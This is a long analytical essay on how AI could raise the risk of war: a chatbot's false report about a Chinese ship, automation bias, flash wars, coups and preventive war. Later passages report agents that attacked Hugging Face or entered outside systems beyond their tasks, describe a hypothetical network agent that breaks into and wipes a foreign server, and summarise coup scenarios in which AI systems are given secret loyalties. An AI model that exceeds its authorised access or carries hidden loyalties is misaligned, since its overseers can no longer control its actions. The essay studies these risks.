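
| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| US forces moved towards intercepting a Chinese ship | Four unnamed sources |
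| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One source |
| The ship's name, its real cargo and the date | Nobody has made these public |
| Which chatbot the analyst used | CNN could not find out |

Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's request for comment. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), which retold the story in October, also cites no official account. Within two days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation by the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter cites public reporting as its basis, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes what happened.

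The reaction from China in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, comes from academics who spoke to the state newspaper Global Times, not from a government statement. The academics used the episode to argue that China and the United States should cooperate on AI safety.

The missing details affect how a repetition could be prevented. A commercial chatbot would not normally have access to secret signals intelligence, so the analyst either used a government system that could search it or pasted it into a chatbot. The outlets that relay CNN's story disagree about this. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied the secret material, while Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot combined it with public sources. The remedy might be a rule for analysts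 if the analyst supplied the material, but it would have to be a change to the government's own software if that software retrieved it.

The least certain claim about the episode is that it almost started a war. The Maritime Executive judges that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which is much more likely than a war. For a war to follow, someone would probably have had to resist or die, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to let the fighting grow. As Perfil notes, the public evidence can't show whether any of this would have happened. The sources do support the claim that aircraft took off because of a chatbot's answer.

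#### Why nobody caught the error sooner

The second use of AI, to format the report, may have done more harm than it seems. A chatbot's answer on a screen looks like it needs checking, but once it is in a standard intelligence report, it looks as if a colleague has already checked it, and commanders are used to trusting such reports. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks took place before the report reached the people planning the operation.

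Suppose five people handle a report in turn, and each has an 80% chance of catching an error if they check for it. If all five check independently, the error gets past them about once in 3,000 times. If only the first checks and the other four rely on that, it gets past them one time in five.

Checking matters even more when threats are rare. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries weapons components, and a tool always flags that ship but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. A search of 1,000 manifests then produces one true alarm and about ten false ones, so each alarm has only about a 9% chance of being true. A commander who reads only that a particular ship is carrying nuclear components cannot know that the alarm is probably false.

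CNN's sources described working conditions that discourage checking. Some intelligence officials said AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several sources said younger analysts in particular were used to the tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian translation of the story. One said similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. These remarks come from the same small group of unnamed people, so they don't show how common the problem is.

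The Government Accountability Office's review of military AI gives some independent support. The auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but an organisation that doesn't monitor a system can't learn how often that system is wrong. The council that parts of the department use to share advice on such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, Military Times reported.

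### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as the analyst apparently did with the manifest. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile. The system needed a person's approval to fire, and its crew approved the shot, killing the jet's two airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to trust the system.

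In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to make such errors. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After giving a first answer, some participants received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn compared participants' willingness to switch with their knowledge of AI and experience with it.

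People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Task difficulty also affected how much people relied on the recommendation.

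If the same curve holds inside an army, giving everybody a chatbot and a short course could increase automation bias before reducing it. Many users of the Pentagon's AI portal probably know enough to be comfortable with a language model but not enough to know when it fails. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and judging a picture of an aircraft is very different from judging a paragraph about a ship's cargo. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is more prone to automation bias than of how often a trained analyst would be fooled.

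Researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, according to Defense One (2026). The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February 2026 found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence in what they already believed. An analyst who suspects a ship could therefore mistake a chatbot's agreement for independent evidence.

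Trusting a machine can reduce errors, however. If an AI system identifies 95 aircraft in 100 correctly and an officer alone identifies 80, an officer who always follows the system makes five errors instead of 20. But these counts don't measure how much harm each error does. If one of the system's five errors starts a fight with a nuclear power, and none of the officer's 20 would have done lasting harm, the officer alone was the safer choice. A sensible rule would let people accept the machine's answer on routine matters and require an independent check before anyone uses force.

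### The school at Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab resembles an error of omission. It shows the same failure to check, although it did not start the war.

Accounts of the death toll differ. The figures already given are consistent with the "more than 150 deaths" in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and the estimate of 120 children in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), based on CNN's reporting, gives nearly 200 children and adults.

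The known details of the investigation come from leaks. Military Times relays a CNN report in which people briefed on the preliminary findings said US Central Command had produced the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show a school. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: officials missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's computer systems did not share data.

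Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people, not AI, but the senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data. Both could be true if people let the database go out of date and software then drew on it. A better-connected system might even have found the analyst's note, and The Decoder points out that AI is supposed to close such gaps.

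Speed made careful checking harder. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for half an hour that day would have required about 21 teams working around the clock. An analysis quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* warns that commanders may become too willing to accept AI-generated targets they are supposed to verify independently. It isn't publicly known whether a person verified this target.

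### How a flash war would unfold

In both of those cases, people made the final decision. In a "flash war", a term that the defence analyst Paul Scharre helped to popularise in his book *Army of None* (2018), two automated systems would respond to each other faster than people could intervene, and each response would trigger the next.

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with drones. Navy A has programmed its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them, and Navy B has programmed its drones to fire on anything that jams them.

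1. One of B's drones locks its radar on to one of A's, perhaps only to identify it.
2. A's drone jams the radar.
3. B's drone treats the jamming as preparation for an attack and fires.
4. A's coastal battery, which has standing authority to destroy whatever directs fire at A's forces, launches a missile at the ship controlling B's drone.
5. The ship has a crew. By the time an officer on either side has read the first alert, people are dead.

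Each rule is defensible on its own, but the rules are dangerous in combination. Neither navy could have tested them together, because each keeps its rules secret from the other. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on a similar interaction between mobilisation plans, but those plans took days to carry out.

Such an exchange grows when each response is stronger than the one before. If each is 20% stronger, the 13th is more than ten times as forceful as the original act. Thirteen responses take 26 seconds if each machine responds in two seconds. They take more than two hours if an officer spends ten minutes on each decision, which leaves time for a telephone call. If each response is instead 20% weaker than the last, the 13th has only about 5% of the original force, however fast the machines are.

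Fast systems are therefore dangerous only if their rules lead them to escalate, so the usual remedies are to cap the force a machine may use without approval or to make it respond to each move with a milder one.

A flash war started by machines would strictly be a battle, since a war continues for weeks only if governments decide to keep fighting. But leaders on both sides would face sunken ships and dead sailors, and neither side could be sure that the other had not ordered the attack. They would still have to decide whether to go to war, in much worse conditions than the day before.

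#### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2.32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

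In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while increasing their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices kept falling because few outsiders wanted to buy. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices began to recover.

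Economists still dispute how much the selling program contributed, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that helped cause the fall. Either way, the crash shows that programs with limited goals can produce a result none of their owners wanted. The selling program was designed to sell contracts, and the traders' programs to make small profits without holding much stock.

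The comparison with war breaks down in several places:

- A market has a referee. The exchange could pause everyone's trading at once, whereas no authority can freeze the weapons of two hostile states.
- Trades are reversible. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most absurd trades, but nobody can cancel a missile that has landed.
- Orders to buy and sell travel at nearly the speed of light. Drones have to fly to their targets and ships run out of missiles, so a physical battle has natural pauses.
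- Withdrawing has the opposite effect. When frightened traders switched off their computers, the shortage of buyers made the crash worse. When one side in a military confrontation stops firing, the exchange usually slows down.

The first two differences make a flash war worse than a flash crash, and the last two make it less likely. Conflict between computer networks most resembles the market, because software can respond within milliseconds and doesn't have to reload. The US Army has plans for agents that attack networks and agents that defend them, and both sides in a crisis could eventually use such systems. But a government would usually treat a network attack as war only if it did serious physical damage.

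#### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame held by Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The game was about a future crisis in East Asia. People played the governments, and both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

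The players also sent messages by changing how much their machines could do without approval, and giving them more freedom signalled resolve. This is a form of Schelling's brinkmanship, because a government that lets its weapons fire on their own makes its threat more believable by giving up some of its ability to back down. Weapons may therefore be on their most automatic settings during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

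Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. For example, a captain might see that a rival ship has turned its guns away, but a program that classifies ships by type and distance would miss this unless someone had designed it to check.

This was one game with imaginary weapons, and its designers decided how fast and how independent the machines would be. The escalation therefore partly reflects their assumptions, and the game can't show how likely a flash war is. The players' use of those settings is more informative because real people made the choices, although they risked nothing.

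The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because an attack that kills people is more likely to provoke retaliation. Leaders who lose only a machine can more easily choose not to retaliate. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

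### How much the machines add to the danger

The best evidence against all these worries is that people rechecked the underlying intelligence and caught the error about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. Kapitonenko, Howard and others who doubt that wars start by accident would expect this, since a government about to confront a major power has strong reasons to check.

CNN's sources say officials took a closer look shortly before the operation, but nobody has explained why. A routine check would be more reassuring, because it would mean the system worked, though late. If the check happened only because one officer was suspicious, a less suspicious officer might miss the next false report. The inspectors general could find out which it was.

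People also make such mistakes without AI. In the summer of 1993, US intelligence concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, which Washington refused, but there was no fighting. The case is so similar to the 2026 one that it is hard to argue that AI created the danger. It also suggests that a boarding in 2026 might have led only to a diplomatic dispute, although in 1993 the United States was not at war in the region and China had agreed to the search.

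People sometimes make mistakes about data that a machine has recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. A faster or more automated system might have prevented the deaths.

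A fair comparison would need the error rates of analysts with and without AI, and nobody has published these for military intelligence. Even if AI lowered the error rate, it could still produce more errors by working faster. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A tool that makes half as many errors per question as a human analyst, but answers ten times as many questions, produces five times as many errors.

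There is no flash war on record. Navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, and these have not set off a chain of retaliation. But the guns destroy missiles that are already on their way and don't attack whoever launched them, so the other side's machines have nothing new to respond to. Systems that strike back on their own have rarely, if ever, faced each other in a crisis. Even 30 such crises without a disaster would not rule out a risk close to 10% per crisis, because at that level of risk, 30 crises would pass without a disaster about 4% of the time.

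In the ship case, officials had time to catch the error because the target was slow. A cargo ship takes hours or days to get anywhere, so they could review the case again after the aircraft had taken off and still call the aircraft back. If a chatbot had misread signs of a missile launch instead of a manifest, its error might have lasted no longer, but the officers would have had only minutes to find it.

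## The argument that people with capable tools are the danger

Nobody in CNN's account of the Chinese ship was looking for a war. Other people may be, and many writers think they are what we should fear most about AI. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. People already have motives for war.
2. AI lowers the cost of acting on those motives, or raises the expected gain.
3. People attack more often when attacking is cheaper or promises more.
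4. Therefore, AI makes war more likely, even if every system does exactly what its owners want.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. The other two premises are more doubtful.

In *Robots as Weapons of War* (2025), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky argues that rivalry between states turns AI into a weapon, because no government will restrain a technology if restraint could help an enemy. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. Skidelsky suggests that rival governments would rewrite this law to protect only people on their own side and to require as much harm as possible to the enemy. A robot that followed the rewritten law would be completely obedient.

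This view is older than today's chatbots. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a small group using AI to gain power over everybody else is a more likely threat than Hollywood's war between AI and humanity. After several AI researchers had warned of human extinction, the technology journalist Carl Franzen wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (September 2026) that he saw a much higher risk in people sending AI on destructive missions. In *The Real Danger Of AI Is That It Is Run By Evil Warmongers* (2026), the columnist Caitlin Johnstone expects the rich and powerful to use AI for the same abuses as before. One of her examples, the Chinese ship, doesn't fit her argument well, because the commanders were acting on a chatbot's mistake.

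### Cheaper weapons and fewer casualties

AI can make an attack cheaper. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how armies increasingly hope to destroy tanks, air defences and even aircraft carriers with inexpensive drones, often built from commercial parts and guided by fairly simple models. Such weapons can also spare the attacker's troops.

In Fearon's model, reducing the losses each side expects from fighting narrows the range of settlements both would accept. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but a smaller misjudgment of the odds of winning can lead to war.

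Casualties matter to leaders partly because they turn the public against a war. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, used survey experiments to study whether drones weaken this restraint on American leaders, and found "important but nuanced effects". McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that such studies overstated the effect, because respondents who hear that a government chose drones may infer that the mission is too dangerous for troops. Their answers then reflect their view of the mission as well as of the weapon. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops would attack. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

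This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that voters will back a war because machines fight it. The participants judged a hypothetical attack, not a war lasting years, in which the number of soldiers killed could affect their support. Leaders who don't depend on voters may also respond differently.

Walsh (2013), in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, found evidence that precise weapons can also reduce support for using force. People expect these weapons to spare civilians, so they are less tolerant of attacks that kill civilians. A government that promised a war with few civilian deaths could therefore lose more support after a strike like the one on the school at Minab.

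Criminals are a clearer example of people with existing motives acquiring cheap tools. According to Kempkey and colleagues, drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels were violent long before that, so a new motive is unlikely to explain the rise. But these figures count only drone attacks, some of which may have replaced shootings or bombings. Kempkey and colleagues also note that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

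### Belief in a quick victory

Leaders may also attack because they expect to win quickly. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often base this expectation on new technology. In 1914 Germany trusted its railways and weapons to defeat France before its army turned to Russia. In 1941 Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. AI could encourage similar hopes, because it speeds up attacks and might seem to offer a way to eliminate an enemy's leaders at the start.

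These examples are better evidence that leaders are overconfident than that technology makes them so. They all come from wars that happened. To show that new weapons make war more likely, one would also have to count the leaders who acquired them and stayed at peace. Brookings suggests that Putin's optimism about invading Ukraine in 2022 came from his easy seizure of Crimea in 2014, an explanation that involves no new weapon.

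The war with Iran supports the warning that fast attacks don't guarantee a quick victory. US forces used AI to strike thousands of targets in the first weeks, but Iran was still hitting back months later. Nobody has shown that confidence in the software influenced Trump's decision to attack.

### Forces that cannot refuse

Leaders need soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but a special unit of the KGB refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the government sent them under other officers.

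*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the possibility that people will refuse unethical orders as one of the human limits on traditional weapons. If an illegal attack requires 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If automation reduces the number of officers to three, that chance rises to 73%. Real officers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

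*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a government's control of its country. A government relies on its police and soldiers for protection, which it risks losing if it mistreats them or the people they come from. The public can also revolt as a last resort. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which a few people could seize power:

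- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone involved in developing AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would keep after the armed forces adopted them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of exclusive access, in which an executive at an AI company and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model. No known coup has relied on AI in any of these ways, so the historical evidence covers only how much coup plotters have needed other people.

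A coup can lead to a civil war if part of the army resists. A leader who no longer needs soldiers' consent to stay in power might also be able to invade a neighbour without it.

Obedient machines could also prevent some wars. The Japanese officers who seized Mukden in 1931 acted without authorisation from Tokyo, and machines that followed only the government's orders would not have done that. Replacing soldiers with such machines removes both the people who might refuse to start a war and those who might start one against orders. Whether this makes war more likely depends heavily on whether the leaders are more aggressive than their officers.

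### A rival's lead as a reason for war

States can go to war over AI as well as use it to fight. If one state is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, a rival may fear that it will soon be at that state's mercy. If the rival also can't rely on promises of restraint, it has the usual reason for a preventive war. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that China might have such a reason if the United States were clearly pulling ahead.

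In a war of this kind, the AI system doesn't have to do anything. It might not even exist yet, as long as the attacker believes it soon will.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang tried to find a source of stability in this danger. Their strategy assumes that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, as Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The threatened superpower would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and if each side expects this, neither should try for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

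Sabotage could escalate from secret interference in a model's training to cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites several precedents, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But China and the United States, unlike Iran and Nazi Germany, can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

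In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would deter anyone the way nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it isn't obvious which step should trigger an attack. A state might also hide its data centres or rebuild them after a strike. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either, because, they note, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could therefore be risking nuclear war to delay a computing project.

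In a comment beneath their article, one of the paper's authors proposed a clearer threshold: thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. The author argued that this would probably take months, giving rivals time to detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) replies that reliable observation is harder than the strategy's supporters acknowledge.

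Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A dispute over a data centre could then go straight from warnings to an act of war.

#### Whether a preventive attack would make sense

Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and a war to stop the rival's project as a loss of 30. If it is sure an attack would work, it should attack once it thinks domination is more than 30% likely. If it thinks an attack has only a one-in-four chance of working, it shouldn't attack even if domination is otherwise certain. And if the rival has nuclear weapons, making the war a loss of 100 too, the government gains nothing by attacking.

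*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would make a preventive war more likely. The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's research that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Warning governments about superintelligence could therefore make an attack seem more reasonable to them.

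Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall et al. also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government could take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly accelerating. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

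A government that fears falling behind has options other than attacking. It could steal the rival's model, which Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do under current security. It could also make itself more resilient to the rival's AI-enabled forces, because a state that can survive being behind has less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States do this, whoever gets ahead.

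### Why cheaper weapons may not mean more war

Cheap weapons also help defenders. A drone that can destroy a tank is at least as useful to the invaded country as to the invader, who has to move tanks across open ground.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of cheaper destruction. The Eisenhower administration relied on them in the 1950s partly because they cost less than large conventional forces. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and the usual explanation is largely that they feared retaliation. A weapon that makes an attack less expensive doesn't make war less harmful to the attacker if the enemy can still retaliate.

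The argument therefore works only if AI helps attackers more than it helps those who defend or retaliate. This is most plausible when a strong state attacks a weak one. Between nuclear powers, it depends partly on whether AI could find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile missiles. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of losing those forces could still make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

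AI might also reduce the disagreements that lead to war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help states monitor arms agreements, make fewer errors of judgment and commit more reliably to their promises. But they also expect it to create uncertainty, because analysts can count missiles far more easily than they can measure what an AI system adds to an army. AI could make some wars less likely and others more likely.

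### Whether technology is neutral

People who blame users often add that technology itself is neutral. The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg wrote in Arab News that AI is socially, morally and ethically neutral, and that people will determine whether it does good or harm. He includes the people who invent and regulate it as well as its users.

He is right in the sense that a drone has no loyalties and deserves no blame for what its owner does with it. But the slogan is much less plausible when people use it to mean that a tool has no influence on what its owners choose to do. We can test this by imagining the same people, with the same motives, and changing only the tool. If they would attack with one tool but not with the other, the tool is part of the explanation. Mekelberg himself points out that cruise missiles, by keeping attackers far from the battlefield, may lower the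 psychological and political barriers to using force. If so, the missiles influence the decision to attack as well as the damage an attack does.

The design of a tool also determines what its owners can do. An interceptor that can only destroy incoming missiles is of little use for bombing a city, but a long-range drone can bomb one easily. The same generals would therefore have different options in a crisis depending on which of the two their army had bought.

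The slogan fits an AI agent less well than it fits a missile. Users can take full responsibility for a tool only if it does roughly what they intend, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI was still responsible for running them, but its intentions don't explain why they chose that target.

### What it would take to rank the risks

People who call human misuse "the real danger" may mean that the other risks don't exist or only that they are smaller. Franzen makes the more modest claim, describing human misuse as a much higher risk. Someone can hold that view and still take accidents and misdirected agents seriously.

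But Franzen compares two different outcomes. When he argues that AI won't threaten us, he means human extinction, while the misuse he fears includes any use of AI to oppress, hurt or kill people. Smaller harms are nearly always more likely than extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that human misuse has a 10% chance of causing a war that kills a million people, and that a loss of control has a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion. Misuse is 100 times more likely, but its expected death toll is 100,000, compared with eight million for the loss of control.

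A useful ranking of the risks would compare the same kind of outcome over the same period, such as wars that kill more than a million people in the next 20 years. It would need the probability and severity of each risk, and a rule for cases with more than one cause. For example, if an ambitious general orders an agent to secure a port and the agent attacks a ship he wanted left alone, counting the war only as misuse would leave out the agent's part in it.

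Kempkey and colleagues show how far researchers are from having such figures, even for a narrower comparison. They study whether smaller wars might create at least about a tenth as much catastrophic risk in the age of AI as wars between great powers. For example, they break the risk of catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm each successful attack does. But they mainly judge whether AI would increase each factor, not by how much. They make no numerical comparison because they have no estimate for wars between great powers. They also warn that separate routes to disaster may share a cause, such as the spread of AI, so adding up their risks could count the same danger twice.

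History supports the argument that human misuse is the danger, because people have started many wars and no AI agent is known to have started one. But capable agents are so new that their record is weak evidence of what they would do with weapons.

Ranking the risks separately can also hide how one leads to another. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between states would raise the risk of war and, by encouraging governments to neglect safety, the risk of losing control of AI. A coup plotter would also raise the risk of losing control, because to seize power with AI he would have to give it wide authority and get rid of many of the people who could have stopped it if it began to pursue goals other than his.

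## What counts as human direction, and what human control can prevent

A coup plotter who gives an AI system wide authority has set its aim, but he may be unable to predict its next step or stop it. He directs the machine without controlling it. When people insist that a human was in charge of a military system, they could mean that somebody did any of four things:

- set the aim
- chose the means
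- approved each act before it happened
- was able to stop the act in time

Setting the aim is human direction, and the other three are parts of human control. A manager who tells an agent to cut a department's travel costs and then goes on holiday has directed the agent but does not control which bookings it cancels.

### Who started the fight in four invented cases

In the first case, a minister orders the destruction of a rival's coastal radar. An officer picks a guided missile, checks the target and fires, and software steers the missile. The rival fires back. The minister started this fight by deciding on it, and the minister's side also struck first, so the software is no more to blame than the missile's engine.

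Suppose two countries dispute a stretch of sea, and one patrols it with an armed drone. A year ago, its ministers approved standing rules that allow the drone to destroy the source of any fire aimed at it. A coastguard crew from the other country fires a warning burst, and the drone sinks their boat. The crew fired first, but the ministers share responsibility for starting the fight because they approved a rule that treats a warning as an attack. If this leads to a war the ministers did not want, the war is inadvertent. If the drone had instead mistaken a flare for gunfire, its own side would have struck first, and any resulting war would be accidental.

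In another country, an administrator at the defence ministry tells an AI agent to "secure" the ministry's network after a series of intrusions. The agent traces the intruders to a server abroad, breaks in and wipes it. The server also carries a neighbour's air-defence data, and the neighbour's radar screens go blank. The ministry's country has struck first, although nobody there decided to. The administrator supplied only the aim, the agent chose the means, and officials made the attack possible by letting the agent reach foreign networks. Any resulting war would be accidental, because an unauthorised act would have set it off. The agents that entered outside systems in 2026 went beyond their tasks in a similar way.

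In a final case, a president asks an AI system for a plan to stop a rival from harassing fishing boats. It produces 90 pages, and she signs them without reading them. An annex contains an order for the navy to seize the rival's patrol ships. The navy does so, and the rival shells a port. The president started this fight, since she gave the order and could have read it. A ruler who signed a general's plan without reading it would also be to blame. But she never compared war with the alternatives, so the war is inadvertent even though she signed the plan.

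| Case | Set the aim | Chose the means | Approved the act | Could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered strike | Minister | Officer | Minister and officer | Yes, until launch |
| Patrol drone | Ministers | Ministers, through the rule | Nobody | Only within seconds |
| Network agent | Administrator | Agent | Nobody | Only if someone was watching |
| Unread plan | President | AI system | President | Yes, easily |

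If a person had to approve every attack, the network agent would probably have had to stop and request approval, and the drone would have had to wait for it. The minister and the president would have met the requirement without acting differently.

### The responsibility gap

The case of the network agent raises a problem that the philosopher Robert Sparrow described in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft run by an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asked whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself should stand trial for the war crime, and rejected all three.

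The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets. They are also not to blame if the machine has learned from experience to make choices they could not predict, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. Armies prefer to blame the commander, just as a commander who orders artillery to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would be punished for decisions he did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and Sparrow saw no prospect of that in the foreseeable future.

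He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. Since he thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

Philosophers call the absence of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap, and several have tried to close it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that somebody must be responsible and suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept the blame in advance for whatever happens. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility.

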